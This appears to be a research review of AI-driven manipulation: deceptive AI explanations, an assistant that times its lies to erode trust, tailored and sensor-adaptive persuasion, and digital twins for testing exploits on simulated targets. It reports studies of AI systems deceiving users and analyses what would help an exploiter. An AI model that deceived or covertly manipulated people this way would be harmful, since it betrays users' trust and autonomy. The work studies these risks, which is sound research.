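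George and colleagues also report that 36% of people resisted the manipulation, and that these people had almost no preference at baseline. Across individuals, the baseline value correlated with susceptibility at −0.60. If this holds up, an exploiter could identify susceptible people from their ordinary play before trying to manipulate them. A record of that play would be part of a profile, but it is far closer to the targeted behaviour than age or personality scores are.

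The correlation may be less impressive than it looks. The corresponding slope was −0.86. If susceptibility here means how far a person's value moved from its baseline, the slope would be −1 even if the adversary brought everyone to the same end point, because those who started lower had further to go. Noise in the baseline would also push the slope toward −1. A stronger test would be to predict where new people end up under an adversary rather than how far they move.

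### Manipulated explanations from an AI adviser

Training an adversary on a model of human behaviour can also work for single decisions. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied people who were given an AI system's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each fact or word counted for or against it. The four tasks were to judge whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was politically biased and whether a comment was toxic.

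For each task, Li and Yin collected 15 decisions from each of 42 to 80 people and trained a network to predict them from the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation, with no information about the person deciding. The network was right about 65% to 79% of the time. They then started with random scores for the explanation and adjusted them step by step until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The total still had to support the AI's recommendation, but the individual scores no longer had to reflect how the AI had reached it.

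In the adversarial version, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions unfair, for example by leading them to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Between 65 and 92 new people per task saw the manipulated explanations, while others saw the same recommendations with explanations from two standard methods. Li and Yin compared how often people made false positive and false negative errors about different groups. The manipulation significantly widened the gap in false positives for income and reoffending, and the gap in false negatives for political bias. The evidence was marginal for toxic comments. Three clear effects on eight measures are weaker support than one might expect for Li and Yin's conclusion that such explanations "easily" influence people.

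They also used the method to steer people towards answers that were more likely to be correct. This raised accuracy in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. In both versions, people rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones. Li and Yin take this to mean that people generally noticed nothing wrong. But each person saw only one kind of explanation, so the ratings do not show how well a suspicious reader could spot the manipulation.

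The manipulation was open-loop and the same for everybody, so population data were enough to shift people's decisions on average. The exploiter may not need a trained network, however. Li and Yin compared the manipulated explanations only with unaltered standard ones, not with the versions they had shown some people while collecting training data, in which some scores were hidden or exaggerated at random. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that misleading explanations could work without a learned model of the reader. Their 205 participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as correct answers with honest ones. Explanations that imitated an expert, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone, were the most effective. Younger people, those with less formal education and those who already trusted AI were more susceptible, so a profile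 of the reader would have helped somewhat. But Fan and colleagues measured trust, and people may trust an answer without acting on it.

### An assistant that chooses when to lie

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained on earlier data with a simpler model whose parameters were estimated during the game. Twenty-five teams of three students each played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. The students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted, and the team scored the points that went to correct answers. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. It then timed its lies to do the most damage, and when it lied, it agreed with the team's most accurate member if that person was wrong.

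The assistant planned its attacks using a model of how trust changes. For 13 teams, this was a neural network trained on an initial dataset. For the other 12, it was a psychological model in which trust depends on how often each player has been right and wrong, with parameters that the researchers estimated after the tenth round. Attacks planned with the neural network significantly lowered scores and did significantly more harm than those planned with the psychological model, whose effect was not statistically significant (P = 0.12). Teams gave fewer points to the assistant's answers as it made more errors, so each lie made later ones less effective.

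Data about other people may explain this result, since ten rounds is very little from which to learn how a particular team awards its trust. But the two attackers also differed in the form of their models, how far ahead they planned and their exact goal. A fairer test would use the same network for both and retrain only one on the current team's first ten rounds.

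## Persuasion trials: generic, tailored and adaptive messages

Li and Yin did not tailor their manipulated explanations to individual readers. An exploiter who knows each reader's age, politics or personality could do so, and language models have made this easy. The value of tailoring depends on how much better a tailored text works than a strong generic message.

### What to compare a tailored message with

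To measure how much an exploiter gains from knowing the target, a trial needs a generic message, one tailored to the reader, and one tailored to somebody else. Suppose readers rate the generic message at 5.0 out of 7, the correctly tailored one at 5.2 and the wrongly tailored one at 4.2. Knowing the target then adds only 0.2 points, because an exploiter without a profile would send the generic message. Comparing the two tailored messages gives a difference of a full point, but 0.8 of that arises because the wrongly tailored message did worse than the generic one.

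The generic message must also be as good as the tailored ones, or tailoring will look more effective than it is. Comparing right and wrong tailoring largely avoids this problem, because the same text can be right for one reader and wrong for another. The fairest generic message is the single text that works best on average, since a competent exploiter without profiles would use that one.

Some studies compare AI with human writers instead. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found that people liked AI-written and human-written advertisements about equally when both were tailored to the reader's personality. When both used general principles, such as appeals to authority, people preferred the AI-written ones by 59.1% to 40.9%. The two results come from separate experiments, so they do not show that general principles work better than tailoring.

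### Trials with older models

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) provides much of the early evidence for tailoring. In seven studies with 1,788 people, the researchers tested advertisements and political appeals that GPT-3 and early versions of ChatGPT had written for people with particular traits, such as an iPhone advertisement for extraverts. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. In one study, people who saw the extraverts' advertisement were willing to pay $33 more for the phone for each additional standard deviation of extraversion.

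Almost all of these effects come from comparing messages that suit the reader with messages that suit someone else. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may have arisen because the mismatched messages did badly, rather than because the matched ones did well. Only the last study, with 297 people, included a generic advertisement. The researchers had measured participants' personalities six to nine months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote each participant an advertisement that addressed their most extreme trait.

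People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one, though nobody in the study had to pay anything. This difference was 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.47). It fell to $58 when the researchers compared each person's answers to both advertisements. For Nike sneakers, the two differences were about $5 and $2, and neither was significant.

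In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found small but consistent gains from matching political advertisements to personality. They estimated that going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people per 100,000. However, they counted anyone who rated the advertisement above the middle of a five-point scale as persuaded, which is a much weaker standard than a changed vote.

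The best-known result for live debate comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the person they faced: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. People who debated GPT-4 when it had been given these facts had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human who had not (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

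That figure combines two changes, because an AI replaced the human and also received a profile. Without the profile, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than the human's, so the profile itself raised the odds by about 49%. This comparison includes only about 300 people, and with P = 0.04 the true gain could be close to zero. GPT-4 without a profile was also a weak opponent. Salvi and colleagues had told GPT-4 to write only a sentence or two at each stage, and when it had no profile, people tended to move away from its position. Human opponents did no better with a profile than without one.

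In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for individual readers on the spot. The messages persuaded people, but the tailored ones were not detectably more persuasive than the untailored ones. Teeny and Matz, who had worked on the personality studies, objected that GPT-4 had barely tailored the messages and that a profile of ten demographic facts was too crude.

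Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accept the first objection but not the second. They point out that real campaigns use such facts, and that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and how people receive messages. But tailoring requires predicting which of two arguments would change someone's mind, and a profile that predicts their view of a policy very well may not predict this.

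### Three ways of tailoring a conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger test. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults took part, and 19 language models tried to move them towards a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers tailored the conversations in three ways:

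- They added the person's initial rating, and the person's own explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with the participants' ratings, explanations and nine facts such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a second model to predict, from all this information, which of several possible replies would persuade the person most, and sent that reply.

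Across all three methods combined, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points on average. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence added about 2.3 more, roughly five times the gain from tailoring. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out and listen to their experiences, did worse than the basic instruction.

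Data about other people were sometimes more useful. A version of the reply-choosing model without personal information was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind at that point in the exchange. It picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This added about 2.3 points for open-source models but only 0.6 for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' candidates were too alike.

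### The cost of a wrong profile

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared all three kinds of message in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the others. Each tailored post addressed one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Wrongly tailored posts addressed the group opposite to the reader's, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

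In the second experiment, readers rated the AI's posts for persuasiveness at 4.94 out of 7 when generic, 4.93 when correctly tailored and 4.55 when wrongly tailored. In the first experiment too, correct tailoring did not raise the ratings and wrong tailoring lowered them. Tailoring made little difference to ratings of the human-written posts, perhaps because people tailored less heavily.

The results for donations were less consistent. In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and Caffier and colleagues report that wrong tailoring reduced donations. In the second, correct tailoring increased donations and wrong tailoring made almost no difference. People gave an average of 13.7% of their bonus to each correctly tailored post, compared with 11.1% to each generic one and 11.0% to each wrongly tailored one.

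The generic comparison is the less reliable one because the first experiment used only 24 generic posts, compared with 576 tailored ones. A few unusually good or bad generic posts could have shifted the result. The opposite group is also close to a worst case, because a real profile is more likely to have one trait wrong than four.

If wrong tailoring carries a penalty, an exploiter needs an accurate profile before tailoring is worth the risk. In the invented example above, with a gain of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.8, the profile would have to be right more than 80% of the time.

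| Trial | What the persuader knew | Gain over a generic message |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, Rome | Most extreme personality trait | 0.24 standard deviations in willingness to pay (0.01 to 0.47) |
| Matz and colleagues, sneakers | Most extreme personality trait | 0.17 standard deviations (−0.06 to 0.40) |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | About 49% higher odds of greater agreement (P = 0.04) |
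| Hackenburg and Margetts | Ten demographic facts | None detected |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, in some cases nine more facts | 0.43 points out of 100 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | None detected in donations |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | 2.6% of the bonus per post (significant) |

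### Why knowing the target adds so little

By the tailoring formula given earlier (gain ≈ 0.4·r·d), a gain of 0.43 points means that r·d is about 1.1. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a choice between two messages and a language model can write any number. Still, the same small gain could come from a small r and a large d, or from a large r and a small d.

If the profile's predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with people's true differences, those differences have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and an exploiter who learned them perfectly by testing each target could gain about 2 points. If the correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation is about 1 point, and testing would reveal almost nothing the profile had missed. The trials in the table don't show which case is right, because none of them repeatedly tested several strategies on the same person. Kaptein and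 Eckles did this on a small scale and found large individual differences, which favours the lower correlation.

A low correlation probably arises because facts about people, even when accurate, are only loosely related to which argument works on them. Poor measurement alone cannot explain it. The personality scores that Matz and colleagues used correlated at about 0.88 with a new test, yet tailoring messages about sneakers still had little effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave their models people's own reasons for their opinions on the very issue under discussion.

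The models may also have made poor use of the personal information they were given. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a message for the whole person. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with or without a profile. Today's models write far better, so these two trials may understate what tailoring could now achieve. The 2025 conversation trials are less likely to understate it, because they used better models, which still gained less than a point from tailoring.

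Suspicion is a weaker candidate. In one study, Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had tailored the advertisements to different personalities, and these participants still preferred the ones that suited them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on personality-tailored political advertisements in three studies, and the tailored advertisements remained more persuasive.

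Most of these trials also consisted of a single sitting, so the persuader had no chance to learn what worked on someone and use it the next time they met. A long acquaintance could make persuasion much more effective than these trials suggest, but they provide no evidence either way.

Finally, a profile may add little to a generic conversation because the conversation is already partly adaptive. People tell the model what they object to, and it answers those objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model for GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. But a conversation also contains far more text than a 200-word message, so its advantage may come more from quantity than from adaptation. Adaptation during conversation also cannot explain why Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from tailoring single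 messages.

### What gives AI its lead over expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, helps to separate the effects of quantity and adaptation. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, AI models and human persuaders argued for one of ten British policies, and participants were not told which kind of partner they had. The models all followed the same generic instruction to provide information, and the study had no tailored condition.

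AI moved people about 14 points on a 100-point scale. It beat ordinary participants by 8.2 points, the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional fundraisers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. By contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies up to May 2025 and found AI and humans equally persuasive on average.

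The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and study what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points. They also restricted some of the models to the debaters' typical length and speed, about 50 words every 92 seconds instead of nearly 300 words almost instantly. The restricted AI was level with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

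The restriction made the messages both shorter and slower, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered. Length seems the more likely cause, because the restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and people's ratings fell most for how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Across conditions, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. These are only correlations, and conditions with more claims differed in other ways too.

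The restricted AI could still respond to what people wrote, and its conversations lasted as many turns as before, so responsiveness alone was evidently not enough to keep it ahead of the experts. The human persuaders also gained no advantage from attending to the listener. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

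Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade more people, including that a long list is more likely to contain the argument a particular person finds convincing. If so, quantity is a substitute for tailoring, and knowing which argument will work matters more to a persuader who can make only three claims than to one who can make 37. Researchers could test this by tailoring both long and short conversations and checking whether a profile helps more in the short ones.

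### Adapting to heartbeats and pupils

Physical responses such as heart rate can reveal more than a person chooses to say. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each held four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received these readings after every reply, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. In the others, it received neither.

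Participants did not know about the readings during the first two conversations. They rated the adaptive chatbot at 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the other chatbot at 2.33, a difference of 1.42 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Over all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the adaptive chatbot's position than towards the other's on a 7-point scale (0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 53% of adaptive conversations and 26% of the others.

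These effects are large, and the persuader was a true closed-loop adversary. But the estimates are imprecise because there were only 24 participants, and the design does not show that the chatbot learned anything useful from the readings. When it had them, it asked a question in 68% of its replies instead of 92%, so people may simply have found a more assertive chatbot more persuasive. Researchers could check this by giving the chatbot the same instructions but readings recorded from somebody else. If it were just as persuasive, the participants' own readings would be irrelevant.

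After the researchers told participants about the sensors, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. They always told participants halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the drop. If a larger study with borrowed readings confirmed the effect, it would be much better evidence for adaptation than anything in the trials of tailored text, and the adaptation would be to a signal that people cannot easily hide.

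### Who is easier to persuade

An exploiter with many possible targets could use profiles to choose whom to approach rather than what to say. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether a standard questionnaire identifies the people who are easiest to persuade. Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed some of the questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In three of the four experiments, they also completed the questionnaire, the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, which covers ten traits.

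Within each experiment, the scale was only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. Across all three experiments combined, people who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to change their answer to the AI's. Most of this came from one of the ten traits, *need for cognition*, which is the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. People lower in it were easier to persuade, by about as much as the whole scale predicted. It was the only trait whose link to persuasion remained significant after correcting for tests of all ten, but only for changes in confidence. Its link to switching answers narrowly missed significance (P = 0.054).

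How sure people were of their answer mattered more. Among those who started with the right answer, the AI's predicted success fell from 82% for people who were 50% confident to 60% for people who were 90% confident. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject were no harder to persuade. An exploiter would therefore do better to ask how sure someone is about the specific question than to give them a personality test.

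The policy debates fit this pattern. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether 14 personal characteristics changed the size of the AI's lead over human persuaders. Only initial opinion of the policy and prior knowledge of it clearly did. The lead was 8.7 points among people fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 among people fairly favourable, who also had less room to become more favourable.

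Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, is not a general defence either. In Zajdler and colleagues' work on the truth effect, people high in this trait were more likely to believe repeated statements. The trait can mark someone as a poor target for argument but a good one for repetition, so an exploiter would need population data on the specific exploit before using it.

### From one country to another

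Most of the trials above recruited British or American participants online, and their results may not hold elsewhere. In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with a language model for at least five exchanges, while others turned over cards with information about the topic. Everyone then rated the belief again.

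The participants may have differed in ways other than nationality, such as how they joined the study, so the results do not show that national culture caused the differences. Whatever the cause, an exploiter could adjust for these differences by collecting new data from people who resemble the target, without testing the target.

### From paid participants to real audiences

Participants in these trials had agreed to take part and were paid. The policy conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long with an unsolicited political chatbot. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that chatbots are about as persuasive per person as human video advertisements, but that the cost of getting voters to talk to them limits their reach.

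The effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to give far more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

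The trials may understate how useful profiles are, because they randomly assign messages to whoever signs up, while real campaigns also choose their audience. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but did affect particular groups. A campaign that knew of those groups in advance could target only the people it expected to influence, even if it sent them all the same message.

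## Simulating a particular person instead of testing them

None of the persuasion trials tried dozens of messages on the same person. A digital twin would let an exploiter test a thousand messages without tiring or alerting the target, then send only the most successful one to the real person. This would work only if the twin responded to attempts at influence much as the target does.

### How researchers build a twin

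Most twins are ordinary language models given a long prompt with information about one person. Researchers instruct the model to imitate that person and ask it questions the person has also answered.

The information can come from several sources. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans, who spent an average of 2.4 hours answering about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has run for 41 years and whose data resemble the mixed records companies keep on their customers. In *Large Language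 Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts.

All of this material is a profile, because none of it records how the person responds to an exploit. Because a twin only draws conclusions from this profile, it cannot reveal the personal remainder, which is the difference between the target and other people with the same profile. But no two people give the same two-hour interview, so the remainder might be small if a model could work out everything an interview implies about someone.

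### Three ways to score a twin

Twins are usually scored on accuracy. Toubia and colleagues calculate it by taking the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, dividing it by the length of the scale, and subtracting the result from 1.

Suppose five people rate a message from 1 to 7 and answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model with no information about them predicts the average, 3, for everyone. Its predictions are off by 1.2 points on average, and the scale spans 6 points, so its accuracy is 1 − 1.2/6 = 0.80.

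People do not repeat their own answers exactly, so researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's *test-retest* accuracy, which measures how closely people match their own earlier answers. If these five people differ from their first answers by 1 point on average when asked again, their test-retest accuracy is 0.83, and the model scores 0.80/0.83 = 0.96. The model then seems to predict people's answers almost as well as their own earlier answers do, even though it cannot distinguish one person from another.

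Researchers can detect this problem by measuring correlation across people. They take one question and check whether the people with higher predictions also gave higher answers. If a model predicts 3 for everyone, the correlation is undefined, but researchers can count it as zero. A model that predicts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for five people, and is 2 points too high for each, has an accuracy of only 0.67 but a correlation of 1. An exploiter looking for the most receptive of the five would want this second model.

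A correlation across questions for one person can mislead in the same way as accuracy. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) point out in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that some questions get higher answers from nearly everyone, so a model that predicts only each question's average will correlate with almost anybody's answers. Six of the 77 papers they reviewed applied simulated answers and compared them with each participant's own across several questions, but none of the six reported how well the average answer would have done.

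### How well twins predict answers

Park and colleagues tested their twins on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the person's answer exactly. In the latest version of the study, twins given both the interview and other survey answers were right 72.8% of the time. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the twins reached about 92% of that rate. An earlier version reported 85%.

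Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would score 59.3%, which is 75% of the test-retest level. Twins given only demographic facts scored barely higher, at 60.4%. But twins given interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and the test-retest level. An exploiter might not need the whole interview, since twins given only the interview scored 69.4%, and still scored 67.1% after the researchers removed a random 80% of the transcript.

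The same twins predicted people's choices in five games played for real money no better than guessing the average choice did. Their typical error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for guessing the average. People's own choices typically differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games.

The first results from Twin-2K-500 also looked good. Its twins were 71.7% accurate, or 87.7% of the test-retest level, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested, such as the average difference between people who see a choice described as a gain and those who see it described as a loss.

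In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. Because many of the questions were new, the results were less likely to be in the models' training data.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All the earlier survey answers | 0.748 |
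| Demographic facts only | 0.746 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 |

The average correlation across people was 0.20 when the twins were given the full survey answers and 0.15 when they were given demographic facts. The twins varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the person it simulated. Newer models did not solve the problem, and the best alternative that Peng and colleagues tried had a correlation of 0.23.

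### Why the results differ

Kinzinger and Hartmann's results look much better than those of Peng and colleagues. Their twins' best accuracy was 78.8%, and their best correlation, from a different model, was 0.59. Park and colleagues report a similar correlation, 0.64, for questions with graded answers. But Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models on Twin-2K-500's experiments and found correlations mostly below 0.30.

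| Study | What the twins had to predict | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Answers to an attitude survey | 72.8% | 0.64 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Other answers from the same household survey | 78.8% | 0.59 |
| Peng and colleagues | Answers in 19 new studies | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Zhang and Ma | Answers in tests of biased judgment and a pricing survey | 67.8–72.0% | Mostly below 0.30 |

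The accuracies are similar, though Park and colleagues' rule is stricter. The correlations vary much more and are highest where the questions most resemble the material in the profile. A person's views on one political issue are a good guide to their views on another, but not to whether an irrelevant number will sway their estimates.

Ahn and colleagues' analysis supports this explanation. They used questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. After they subtracted each question's average, 61% of the remaining variation was stable and the rest was noise. A small part of the stable variation came from some people's tendency to give high or low answers in general. Most of it was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander.

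The twins recovered only about a tenth of this question-specific variation, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. A single direct answer was far more informative than hundreds of answers to other questions. A single response to an advertisement would be less informative, because it is much noisier than a survey answer. The twins recovered about a quarter of the question-specific variation on ten questions about which policies people supported, but less than 1% on 29 others from the repeated experiments.

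An exploiter could do better with ordinary statistics. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the same personal data, but also trained it on other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. The regression explained 15.4% of the variation between people, while the twins explained 5.3%. If the same holds for exploits, testing one on strangers and relating their responses to their profiles would predict the target's response better than simulating them with a twin.

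Di Cursi and colleagues asked models to complete a personality questionnaire as the writer of a set of Facebook posts would, and compared the results with answers produced without the posts. The posts did not consistently help. The models did best for people with middling scores and often gave central answers for people with very high or low ones. This is a problem for someone looking for a rare weakness, who would be interested in the people with extreme scores. Current models may do better than the older ones used in the study.

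### Twins that lack their person's biases

Language models know a great deal and reason more consistently than most people, and a twin keeps these abilities unless the prompt suppresses them. In one of Zhang and Ma's tests, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing a high or low number, which usually pulls their estimate towards it. Three of the models instead gave the correct answer, 54, in at least 93% of cases, regardless of whom they were simulating.

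Similar failures occurred in other tests. About 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, but in the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures, only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins refused it. Five of the six models reversed the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it. Each model reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 biases that the real participants had shown.

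Peng and colleagues found that their twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. Some of the twins' biases may therefore come from descriptions of published research rather than from the profiles of the people they simulate. An exploiter who tested a well-known trick on a twin could see it work even if it would fail on the real person.

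### Training models on human behaviour

Researchers can also change the model instead of relying on the prompt. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model they had trained further on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that this training improved predictions for people who were not in the training data, and also for new tasks.

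Centaur is good at predicting how people behave in experiments, but not necessarily at imitating one person from a biography. When Peng and colleagues used it as the basis for their twins, it did worse than a general-purpose model. They suggest this may be because Centaur is built on an older model or because their questions were in an unfamiliar format.

Binz and colleagues followed Centaur with Psych-201, a larger test of how closely models match human behaviour. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann's summary of the results, the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it behave less like people. Describing a person to an ordinary chat model did not improve its predictions of individuals. The models that exploiters can most easily use as twins may therefore be poorly suited to simulating a particular person.

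Training models on participants' own data has had mixed results. Ahn and colleagues examined a model trained on the Twin-2K-500 participants' earlier answers. Its answers became more diverse, varying almost as much as real people's, but they did not match the individual participants any better and recovered less than half as much question-specific variation as before. By contrast, Park and colleagues raised accuracy on the General Social Survey from 69.0% to 75.2% by training a model on interviews and surveys.

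The difference probably arose because Park and colleagues' training data included other people's answers to the test questions. Ahn and colleagues' regression had the same advantage. A model trained on many people's responses to an exploit might likewise predict the target's response better, but the exploiter would first have to try the exploit on those people.

### Predicting an answer and predicting an effect

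An exploiter needs to know how much a message will change what somebody thinks or does, which is harder to predict than their answer to a question. A twin can score well on accuracy without predicting this change, because most of the score comes from the person's starting point. Suppose someone rates a policy at 60 out of 100, and a message raises their rating to 65. A twin that is given the first rating and predicts no change has an accuracy of 0.95. A twin that predicts a drop to 58 still has an accuracy of 0.93, even though it gets the direction of the change wrong.

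Individual effects are also harder to check than opinions. Researchers can ask someone for an opinion and compare it with the twin's, but measuring an effect in one person takes repeated trials.

Simulations have had some success at predicting average effects, which are easier to check. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both the participants and their twins. The experiments with larger effects on people also had larger effects on twins (a correlation of 0.92), but the effects on twins were a median of 4.9 times as large as those on people. Five experiments are too few to show that the ranking would hold in other experiments. If it does, twins could help an exploiter decide which of several messages to test first on real people.

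Predicting an average effect does not require knowing anything about individuals. Wang and colleagues point out that shuffling the twins' answers among the people in each experimental group would leave the average effect unchanged. They reconstructed 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data and found that twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about who differed from the average. Predicting the average may be enough for someone addressing a crowd, but not for someone targeting one person.

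### Comparing twins with people who faced an influence attempt

In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) worked on a problem close to the exploiter's, though they aimed to help people stop smoking. Each of 301 young smokers rated ten messages on a five-point scale for content quality and for how much they would help with cravings and with quitting. A language model acting as the smoker's digital twin received the smoker's profile and their ratings of seven messages, then predicted their ratings of the other three.

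The best twins predicted the exact rating 45% to 49% of the time, depending on the question. They were given the person's profile and seven earlier ratings of similar messages. Models without those ratings reached at most 39%. The twins may have learned mainly that some people rate everything highly, which would not help anyone choose the best message for a given person. A fair test would compare the twins with a prediction based on the average of the person's seven ratings. The smokers also rated how helpful the messages seemed, and a message that seems helpful may not change behavior.

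For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 British adults rate their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three comments from a debating forum, and rate it again. Each person did this for three topics. Six language models then simulated each person from demographic facts, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and the first rating.

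The models' predictions of the second rating were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average. The simulated opinions changed more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. Removing the demographic and personality information from three of the models made no consistent difference. Personality and almost all the demographic facts did not predict changes in the real participants' opinions, so even a perfect model could have learned little from them.

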